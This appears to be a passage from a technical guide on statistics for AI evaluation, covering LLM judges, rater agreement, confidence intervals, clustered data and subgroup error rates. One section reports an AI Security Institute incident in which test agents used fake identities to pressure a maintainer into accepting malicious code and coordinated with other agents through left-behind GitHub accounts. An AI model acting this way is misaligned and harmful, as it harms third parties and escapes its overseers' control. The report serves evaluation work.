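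A judge can look accurate and still save little or no human marking. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. Using Claude Sonnet 5 with the correction would take about four times as many human marks as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy directly. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model saved any human marks, and the best needed about 30% fewer. No pairing saved any on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. These counts are best cases, since they assume unlimited judge marks and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers in the human-marked set.

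Choi and colleagues had more success using the human marks directly. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the confidence the model reported, then drew a random sample from each confidence band in proportion to its size. With 200 marks, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample (calculated from the accuracy). This method works even if the model's confidence isn't well founded. However, drawing equal numbers from every band raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few bands.

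Evaluators often need to know only whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a maximum share of flagged outputs, then lowers the maximum to allow for uncertainty about the judge. In the invented example, a 3% limit on failures would become a 5.3% limit on flagged outputs. With 1,000 human marks, the allowance lowers this to about 4.3%, so a model with 5% of its outputs flagged would fail the test even though its estimated failure rate is 2.6%.

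Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. When the judge was good, the method approved safe models more often than human marks alone did, though PPI usually did better than both. Their theorem on the risk of approving an unsafe model includes an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow, although they describe that risk as strictly controlled. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures. They also warn against using the same human marks to choose the judge and then to correct it.

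Correction can make a result worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared estimate of the judge's sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. PPI++, with separate human marks for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

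The shared correction failed because the judge's error rates differed between the two models. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnified the mismatch. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, with an interval, before relying on a correction. That would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the check looked reasonable. The two models were practically level in mathematics, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

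### When experts disagree

All these methods treat the human marks as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a procedure fixed in advance. Two doctors who read the same chart may well disagree about whether an infection caused the organ damage, so testers should measure how often experts disagree. The usual way is double marking, in which two experts mark the same outputs without seeing each other's marks or the judge's.

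Suppose two experts each flag 30 of 1,000 outputs, and 15 of these are the same. They agree on 970 outputs, or 97%, which sounds excellent. But if each had flagged 30 at random, they would have agreed on about 94.2%. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.970 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each expert had flagged half of the outputs, the same 97% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.94. Because kappa depends heavily on how common failures are, it is best to publish the counts alongside it. In this example, the experts agree on only a third of the 45 outputs that either of them flagged.

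Next, a third expert adjudicates the 30 disputed outputs, or the two experts settle them by discussion. An adjudicator should not know who gave which mark, because they may defer to a senior colleague. Adjudicating disputes can't correct mistakes that both experts made, so the third expert should also check a random sample of the outputs on which the first two agreed. The overlap between the two experts' flags gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. If the adjudicator upholds all 45 flags, each expert found 30 failures, 15 of which the other also found. If they miss failures independently, the total is about 30 × 30 ÷ 15, or 60, so both missed about 15. Both experts are likely to miss subtle failures, so the real number is probably higher.

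Some disagreements have no right answer. Experts may agree on all the facts about a chatbot's medical advice and still differ on whether it was too blunt to be acceptable. A single verdict would hide that disagreement. In the example, the failure rate is 1.5% if both experts must object and 4.5% if one objection is enough. Testers can report both figures, or define the failure rate as the average share of experts who object, which is 3%. For dangerous outputs, it seems prudent to count a single objection as a failure until someone investigates it. An LLM judge may be as good as the task allows if it disagrees with an expert no more often than another expert does.

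### The lowest error rate a test can show

If a grader has a specificity of 97%, meaning it wrongly flags 3% of correct answers, a model that makes no mistakes will have a measured failure rate of about 3%. Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured failure rate. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, a model that fails on 0.5% of them will have a measured failure rate of about 2.5%, and one that fails on 1% will have a measured rate of about 3.0%. The first model makes half as many mistakes as the second, but its measured rate is only about a sixth lower.

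Subtracting the expected false flags is only as accurate as the testers' estimate of how many to expect. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and testers want a standard error of half that rate. With the hypothetical judge, people would have to mark about 20 million acceptable outputs to estimate its specificity precisely enough. Without a judge, they could reach the same standard error by marking about 40,000 outputs.

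Having experts recheck every flag is usually better. In the invented example, they would read 50 outputs per thousand and confirm about 21 of them. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 80% gives 26 failures per thousand, as before, but the judge's specificity no longer affects the estimate. The floor then depends on how often the experts uphold a false flag. If they uphold 2% of false flags, a flawless model's measured failure rate would drop from 3% to 0.06%.

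## Putting a confidence interval on an error rate

Even with perfect labels, an error rate is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of cases. At Tufts, the alert caught 19 of the 54 sepsis cases among patients under 34, a sensitivity of 35.2%. Over another eleven weeks at the same hospitals, the young patients would be different, and the alert might catch 14 or 25 of 54 cases. A confidence interval indicates roughly how far the figure could move for this reason alone. It is a range computed from the sample by a method designed to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The actual share is called the method's coverage, and for some popular methods it is well below 95%.

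### Four intervals for a proportion

Suppose that *x* of *n* independent cases have the outcome of interest, so the observed rate is *r* = *x* ÷ *n*. The simplest interval is the normal approximation:

*r* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle. The square root is the standard error. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve more and more closely as their number grows.

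The weak point is that the standard error uses the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this. A candidate for the true rate stays in the interval if the observed rate lies within *z* standard errors of it, and each candidate supplies its own standard error. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[*r* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

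The middle of this interval sits slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate does.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, drops the bell curve and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the true rate at which *x* or more such outcomes would turn up in only 2.5% of samples, and its upper end is the rate at which *x* or fewer would. Both ends are points on a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers:

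lower end = B(0.025; *x*, *n* − *x* + 1)  and  upper end = B(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

Here B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the *q*-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The lower end is 0 if *x* is 0, and the upper end is 1 if *x* equals *n*.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the testers believed about the rate before the test. If they considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, their belief after the test is a Beta distribution too, and its middle 95% runs

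from B(0.025; *x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1) to B(0.975; *x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1)

Given the prior and the data, the true error rate has a 95% probability of lying within a 95% credible interval. The 95% in an ordinary confidence interval is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate over many samples, though people often read it as the probability that one particular interval contains it.

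The table applies the four formulas to the young Tufts patients and to an invented test with no failures in 20 cases.

| Method | 19 of 54 caught | 0 of 20 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 22.4% to 47.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 23.8% to 48.5% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 22.7% to 49.4% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Beta posterior | 23.8% to 48.6% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

For the young patients, the choice of method hardly matters. On any of them, the alert may miss half of the sepsis cases in this group or three quarters. In the invented test the normal interval collapses to zero width, because an observed rate of zero makes the standard error zero, and a reader would conclude that 20 cases had proved the model flawless. If one, two or three of the 20 had failed, the same formula would have put the lower end below zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show intervals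 of both kinds for language models on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. (What zero failures can establish about a very rare failure is a matter of sample size, which comes later.)

Wilson's interval is a good default. Clopper and Pearson's interval suits a formal acceptance test because its coverage is never below the stated level, but it is often wider than necessary. The Beta posterior is useful when testers have prior knowledge or want to extend the analysis to grouped data. The normal formula is fine for a rough calculation when errors and correct results are both common. An acceptance test usually needs only an upper bound, and for a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645 instead of 1.96.

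### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated results, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range 0 to 1. For each, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated the experiment five times. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every size.

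The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all accuracies, most of which are far from 0 and 1, where the normal interval works best. It therefore understates the problem for high-stakes models, which should have error rates close to zero. For a model that fails on 2% of cases, the normal interval's coverage with 100 cases is only about 87%, calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Most of the loss comes from the 13% of samples that contain no failures. Wilson's interval has about 95% coverage for the same model.

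The Bayesian intervals did well partly because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the intervals use as their prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that mostly do well or mostly do badly, while keeping the uniform prior. Bayesian coverage was then generally at least as good as the normal interval's, which is a weaker result than reaching 95% coverage. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model, and Bayesian intervals for most harder problems.

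Other comparisons also favor replacing the normal interval but differ on what to use instead. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but it fell as low as 89% with 11 cases and a true rate of 95%. That paper favors the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds roughly two successes and two failures to the data before applying the normal formula. Its coverage never dropped below 92.5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval after tests on simulated and real evaluations, although a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior did equally well. When an interval that is too narrow could get an unsafe model approved, the extra width of the Clopper-Pearson interval seems justified.

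Miller (2024) defends the normal approximation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which sets out the theory for language-model tests and recommends publishing every score with its standard error and the number of questions. Miller applies the approximation to tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues also accept it for benchmarks with thousands, so their positions are closer than they look.

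When failures are rare, though, even thousands of questions may be too few for the normal approximation, because its accuracy depends on the number of failures as well as the number of cases. If a model fails on 2 of 10,000 cases, the normal interval runs from −0.008% to 0.048%, and Wilson's from 0.005% to 0.073%. The normal formula puts the upper end, which is the one that matters for safety, about a third too low.

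### Cases that come in groups

All four formulas assume independent cases. Ten questions about one document are not independent, because a model that misreads the document will probably get several of them wrong. The design effect measures how much this costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation. The correlation is 0 if two cases from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups, and 1 if all the cases in a group always come out the same. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. In an invented test with 500 questions on 50 documents and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 500 questions are worth about 135 independent ones. The true standard error is √3.7, or 1.9, times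 the one from the simple formula.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. The MGSM benchmark has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that treating the ten versions of each problem as a group made the standard error of one model's score 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The standard error tripled on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Testers therefore have to measure the effect on their own data.

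Miller's calculation doesn't require an estimate of *ρ*. For each group, add up the differences between its scores and the overall average, and call the total *T*. Then

clustered standard error = √(*T*₁² + *T*₂² + … + *T*ₖ²) ÷ *n*

The differences mostly cancel if a group's results are unrelated, so *T* stays small, but they add up if the model does badly on the whole group.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) shows that the simple interval can be much too narrow when many questions come from the same source problems. Its tests drew questions from fewer and fewer source problems in GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many versions of each problem. The simple interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the true spread of the results tripled, and coverage fell from 99% to 54%. With ten versions of each of ten problems, the simple standard error was about 3.4 points.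 Multiplying it by the square root of the design effect gave 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The same correction raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets.

When there are only a few groups, the corrected intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals with clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely on small test sets, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size. Adding questions about the same documents won't help much. With a correlation of 0.3 within each document, any number of questions about 50 documents can provide at most as much information as about 167 independent questions (50 ÷ 0.3).

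The 31,951 stays in the Tufts data belong to 25,760 patients, or about 1.24 stays per patient. This clustering is mild and probably has little effect on the intervals.

### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows why the unit of analysis matters for a confidence interval. In July 2026, AISI was running AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, on a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks. It made 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

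Ten of the 122 runs contained at least one of the 19 actions, a rate of 8.2% with a Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing 19 by 122 would give 15.6%, which is neither a share of runs nor a share of actions, because a single run can contain several actions. According to AISI, most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

That interval applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Neither condition reflects how the public gets these models. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions, and it cannot be estimated from these runs.

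The 8.2% also depends on how often the institute ran each model. The report attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. Mythos 5 therefore accounts for nine of the ten runs with such actions. Nine of its 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one run in 35 gives an interval from 0.5% to 14.5%. The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs.

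Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left messages on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The interval of 4.5% to 14.4% is therefore probably too narrow. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent runs, for instance, the interval would be 3.6% to 17.8%.

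### Repeated runs of one task

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 60,000 agent runs, using three models, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove the randomness. An improvement of two or three points between published scores may therefore be noise.

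Repeated runs of a task form a group, like questions about one document, so testers should average the runs for each task and compute the standard error from those averages. If each of *n* tasks gets *K* runs,

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

The variance between tasks reflects differences in difficulty, and the variance within tasks reflects the model's inconsistency. Running each task more times reduces only the variance within tasks. Miller works through a case where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, which makes the variance within tasks twice the variance between them. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

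How much repetition helps depends on the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations between 0.304 and 0.774 for different models on GAIA, a benchmark for agents. By the formula above, ten runs per task would reduce the standard error by 39% at the lower value and by only 11% at the higher one.

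Mustahsan and colleagues also argue that when developers replace an agent in a larger system, they can trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. That seems wrong as a general rule. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a correlation of zero, because its tasks don't differ in difficulty, yet it would be better than almost any agent it replaced.

For high-stakes use, it matters whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. The first has an independent 90% chance of success in every run of every task, so its chance of succeeding ten times in a row on a given task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The second always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it succeeds ten times in a row on 90% of them. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of several runs of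 a task succeed, as a pessimistic measure, and how often at least one does, as an optimistic measure.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, unless the model will run at that temperature in use. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions. Repeating questions reduces only the first kind. In Miller's true-or-false example, the variance between questions triples.

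### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The interval should include the variance between questions only if the score is meant to describe more than the exact questions in the test. In their February 2026 report for NIST, Keller and colleagues call accuracy on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty because the set is fixed, so the formula includes only the variance within questions.

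In Miller's example of 200 questions of evenly spread difficulty, one run per question gives a standard error of 2.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.5 for generalized accuracy. Ten runs per question reduce the first to 0.9 but the second only to 2.2. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the results don't show which would do better on similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes such pairs among the 22 leading language models that Keller and colleagues tested. It adds that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

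Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the probability *q* of a correct answer:

ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = ability − difficulty

It is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. Averaging *q* over that population gives the generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this method gave estimates similar to plain averages but with narrower intervals.

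The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties, which the data can only partly check. In return, the mixed model shows which questions are hard. Chemistry questions were the hardest on GPQA-Diamond, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the language models. A set of the models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The table questions varied more in difficulty, and the models were more consistent on each one, so a tester looking for particular questions that reliably cause failure would have better prospects with the tables.

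Generalized accuracy is usually the relevant quantity for a model that will meet new cases, but it extends only to questions like those in the benchmark. Miller also treats the questions as random draws from a larger unseen population, though few benchmarks are random samples of any population. A confidence interval can't correct for a benchmark that differs from the cases the model meets in use.

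### Comparing two models on the same cases

If two models are tested on different sets of cases, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂²), where *SE*₁ and *SE*₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. If they are tested on the same cases, a paired analysis is usually more precise. It subtracts one model's result from the other's on each case and treats the differences as a single sample, so a case that is hard for both models no longer adds noise.

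In an invented test of 1,000 cases, Model A fails on 50 and Model B on 35, and 25 of those cases defeat both. Only A fails on 25 cases, then, and only B on 10. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of cases on which only A or only B fails. That comes to 0.59 points, so the 95% interval for B's advantage of 1.5 points runs from 0.3 to 2.7. An unpaired analysis would have a standard error of 0.90 points and an interval from −0.3 to 3.3, which leaves open whether B is better at all. Looking at whether the two models' own intervals overlap would also mislead here. They run from 3.8% to 6.5% and from 2.5% to 4.8%, and they overlap even though the paired interval excludes zero.

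Only the 35 cases on which the models differ provide information about which is better. When there are few such cases, testers can put a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval on the share in which one model does better. Here B does better on 25 of the 35, or 71%, with a Wilson interval from 55% to 84%, which excludes an even split. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small test sets, the non-Bayesian intervals they tried for the size of a paired difference contained the true difference far less often than stated. They recommend a Bayesian analysis, which also gives the probability that one model is better than the other.

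Developers can calculate in advance how many questions they need to compare two models. In Miller's example, the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and each model's score on a given question doesn't vary between runs. Detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, then takes about 969 independent questions. With 198 questions and realistic variation between runs, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten.

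### Measures that are not proportions

The AUC is not the share of *n* independent cases that pass or fail, so none of the four formulas applies to it. Nor do they apply to the F1 score, a common measure that combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

For the Tufts alert, this is about 0.23.

The usual solution is the bootstrap, which uses the sample as a stand-in for the population. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes the simplest version. A program draws a new set of cases from the original ones with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the measure on the new set. After a thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the interval. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap adjusts those percentiles to account for bias and skew.

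The bootstrap is easy to apply to almost any measure, but it can't produce cases that the sample lacks. If the original test contains no failures, neither does any resample, and the interval has zero width again. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for both plain accuracy and F1 were too narrow on small test sets. For F1, they recommend adding one to each of the four counts in the two-by-two table, drawing many sets of proportions from the corresponding Bayesian distribution (a Dirichlet, which extends the Beta to more than two categories), and computing F1 for each set. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, where the standard error formula is enough.

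When data are grouped, a bootstrap interval has to resample whole groups. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models on games, using groups of repeated trials that shared a prompt and a history. Bootstrap intervals that resampled whole groups were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated every trial as independent, and 7.6 times as wide for the estimate that pooled all the models. The equivalent at a hospital would be to resample patients, keeping all of each patient's stays together.

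Tuttle and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples to compute the intervals around their AUCs. Across all stays at Tufts, the patient-level AUC is 0.86, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.87. For patients under 34, the AUC is 0.87, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.92. This interval is five times as wide because the group had few sepsis cases.

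## Comparing error rates across known groups

To find weaknesses that an overall error rate hides, testers usually choose groups of cases in advance, estimate the error rate in each group with an interval, and compare the results. (Software can also search for weak groups that nobody thought of, but that needs different safeguards.)

### Choosing groups and checking their size

A good list of groups starts from what people already know about the task. For a sepsis alert, the list should include patients taking drugs that suppress the immune system, because they can have a serious infection without a fever. It should also break down the hospital's patients by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, and cover the conditions of use, such as emergency departments and night shifts. Testers should write the list before they see any results, or they may pick out a gap to report only because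 it is unusually large.

Next they need to check whether each group has enough cases. To estimate an error rate to within a margin *h* at 95% confidence, the number required is about

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *h*²

where *r* is the rate they expect. A 10% rate and a margin of 3 points give 385 cases, and halving the margin quadruples the number. Estimating the difference between two such groups to within 3 points takes about 770 cases in each, because both rates are uncertain.

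Only patients with sepsis count towards a miss rate. The three Tufts hospitals had 54 such patients under the age of 34 in eleven weeks, and at that pace they would take about 18 months to reach 385.

Groups shrink quickly when testers combine characteristics. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients from US hospitals. It contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the patients by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gave 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten patients. Testers often drop such groups or merge them into "other", so nobody finds out how well the model works for them. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*,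 count far more groups, 2,592, in a plausible European audit covering nationality, ethnicity, gender and three yes-or-no characteristics.

### The Tufts alert by age

Tuttle and colleagues broke down their patient-level results by age, using the same alert threshold of 25 for everyone:

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| Stays with sepsis | 54 | 445 | 550 |
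| Prevalence | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 35.2% | 58.9% | 67.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 91.1% | 67.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.9% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.5% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The gap in sensitivity between the youngest and oldest groups is 32 percentage points. Its 95% interval, calculated from these figures, is 19 to 45 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Yet the AUC, which measures how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it, is higher for the young patients.

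Most of the gap probably comes from the shared threshold. Sepsis is ten times as common in the oldest group, so a score that tracks risk should be higher there, and it is evidently higher even for older patients without sepsis. The alert went off in about 35% of stays by patients over 69 and 1% of stays by patients under 34, and more frequent alerts mean higher sensitivity and lower specificity. If scores for patients without sepsis followed a bell curve in each group, the threshold of 25 would be 2.4 standard deviations above the average for the youngest group and 0.5 above the average for the oldest.

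A hospital could lower the threshold for young patients until the alert caught two thirds of their cases too. Assuming the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal spread, this would have caught about 17 more cases at Tufts and added roughly 360 to 890 false alerts. The range is wide because such curves can match either the published AUC or the published sensitivity and specificity, but not both. Each extra case caught would have come with 21 to 52 extra false alerts, compared with about six false alerts for each true alert across all ages. The hospital might still think the change worthwhile, but the low sensitivity among the young doesn't by itself show that the threshold is wrong for them.

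Prevalence also affects how much an alert means:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the alert had the same sensitivity and specificity for the young as for the over-69s, its positive predictive value among the young would be 1.5% instead of 22.9%. The formula implies that when two groups differ in prevalence, a model can have the same sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value in both only if it never raises a false alert.

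The ranking of the groups therefore depends on the measure. The alert is most sensitive for the over-69s but does best for the under-34s on every other measure in the table. As with Epic's model for children, negative predictive value is the least helpful measure because sepsis is rare. Sensitivity and the number of false alerts per true one seem the natural measures for a safety alert.

Tuttle and colleagues are only partly right to describe the model's performance as similar across racial groups. Sensitivity was 63.1% for white patients and 59.7% for Black patients, but only 77 Black patients' stays involved sepsis. The interval for the difference runs from 8 points higher for Black patients to 15 points higher for white patients, so the data can't rule out a serious gap. Specificity was 84.7% for white patients and 94.0% for Black patients, so white patients without sepsis set off false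 alerts two and a half times as often as Black patients without sepsis. Age may explain some of that difference if the white patients were older on average.

### Comparing many groups at once

Suppose a model works equally well in 20 groups, and testers check each group for a difference at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testers who check a long list of groups will therefore usually find an apparent weakness, even if the model works equally well in all of them.

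The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, the threshold for each test is 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the groups overlap, but it makes each interval about 54% wider. Restoring the original width would take 2.4 times as many cases.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that were flagged wrongly. Testers first compute a p-value for each group, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. They sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k* × 5% ÷ *m*, and flag the first *k* groups. In an invented test of 20 groups, the five smallest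 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, testers would flag five groups. Bonferroni flags one, because only 0.001 is below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four, because the fourth p-value, 0.009, is below 4 × 0.0025 = 0.010, while the fifth is above its limit of 0.0125 and the rest are above theirs.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) argue that certifying a group's performance as adequate calls for more caution than flagging it as weak, because a false certificate leaves people exposed to a bad model, while a false flag wastes some effort. They flag groups using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and certify them using bounds that hold for every group simultaneously.

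The simultaneous bounds come from a bootstrap. For each resample, a program recomputes every group's error rate and records the largest deviation from the original estimates, after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of those largest deviations is *t*. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin for any group with at least 1% of the cases is then

margin = *t* × *s* ÷ √*P*

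where *s* is the standard deviation of the results over all cases and *P* is the group's share of them. Since *t* covers the worst deviation in nearly all resamples, it covers the others too. Results for overlapping groups, such as women and women under 30, tend to be off in the same direction, and the bootstrap takes account of this. Bonferroni ignores it and so demands more than necessary.

The method can handle a very large number of groups. In one simulation, a model predicted ranges designed to contain the true value in 90% of cases overall. Cherian and Candès used 4,000 cases to check 1,275 overlapping stretches of the input variable, which had a total length of 5. They could state with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every stretch of length 1.

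The guarantee is exact only in large samples. When Cherian and Candès simulated bounds with a stated confidence of 90%, all the bounds held at once in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600. The more serious limitation with small samples was that the bounds certified few of the adequate groups, only 15% with 100 cases compared with 74% with 1,600. The flagging method was conservative. When the task was to predict income from census data, the share of false flags stayed well below the method's 10% limit at every sample size.

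Cherian and Candès also re-examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk label predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Using records of 6,781 defendants, Cherian and Candès looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false-positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every group under 25, and among Black defendants the excess false positives were concentrated in the young.

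Positive predictive value, the share of defendants labelled high-risk who reoffended, was instead higher for Black defendants than for white ones, by at least 1.87 points at 90% confidence. The groups whose positive predictive value was more than 5 points below average were women, women under 25 and white women under 25. As at Tufts, the group with the worst results depends on the measure, and a comparison by race alone would not have shown the role of age.

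### Who has to prove what

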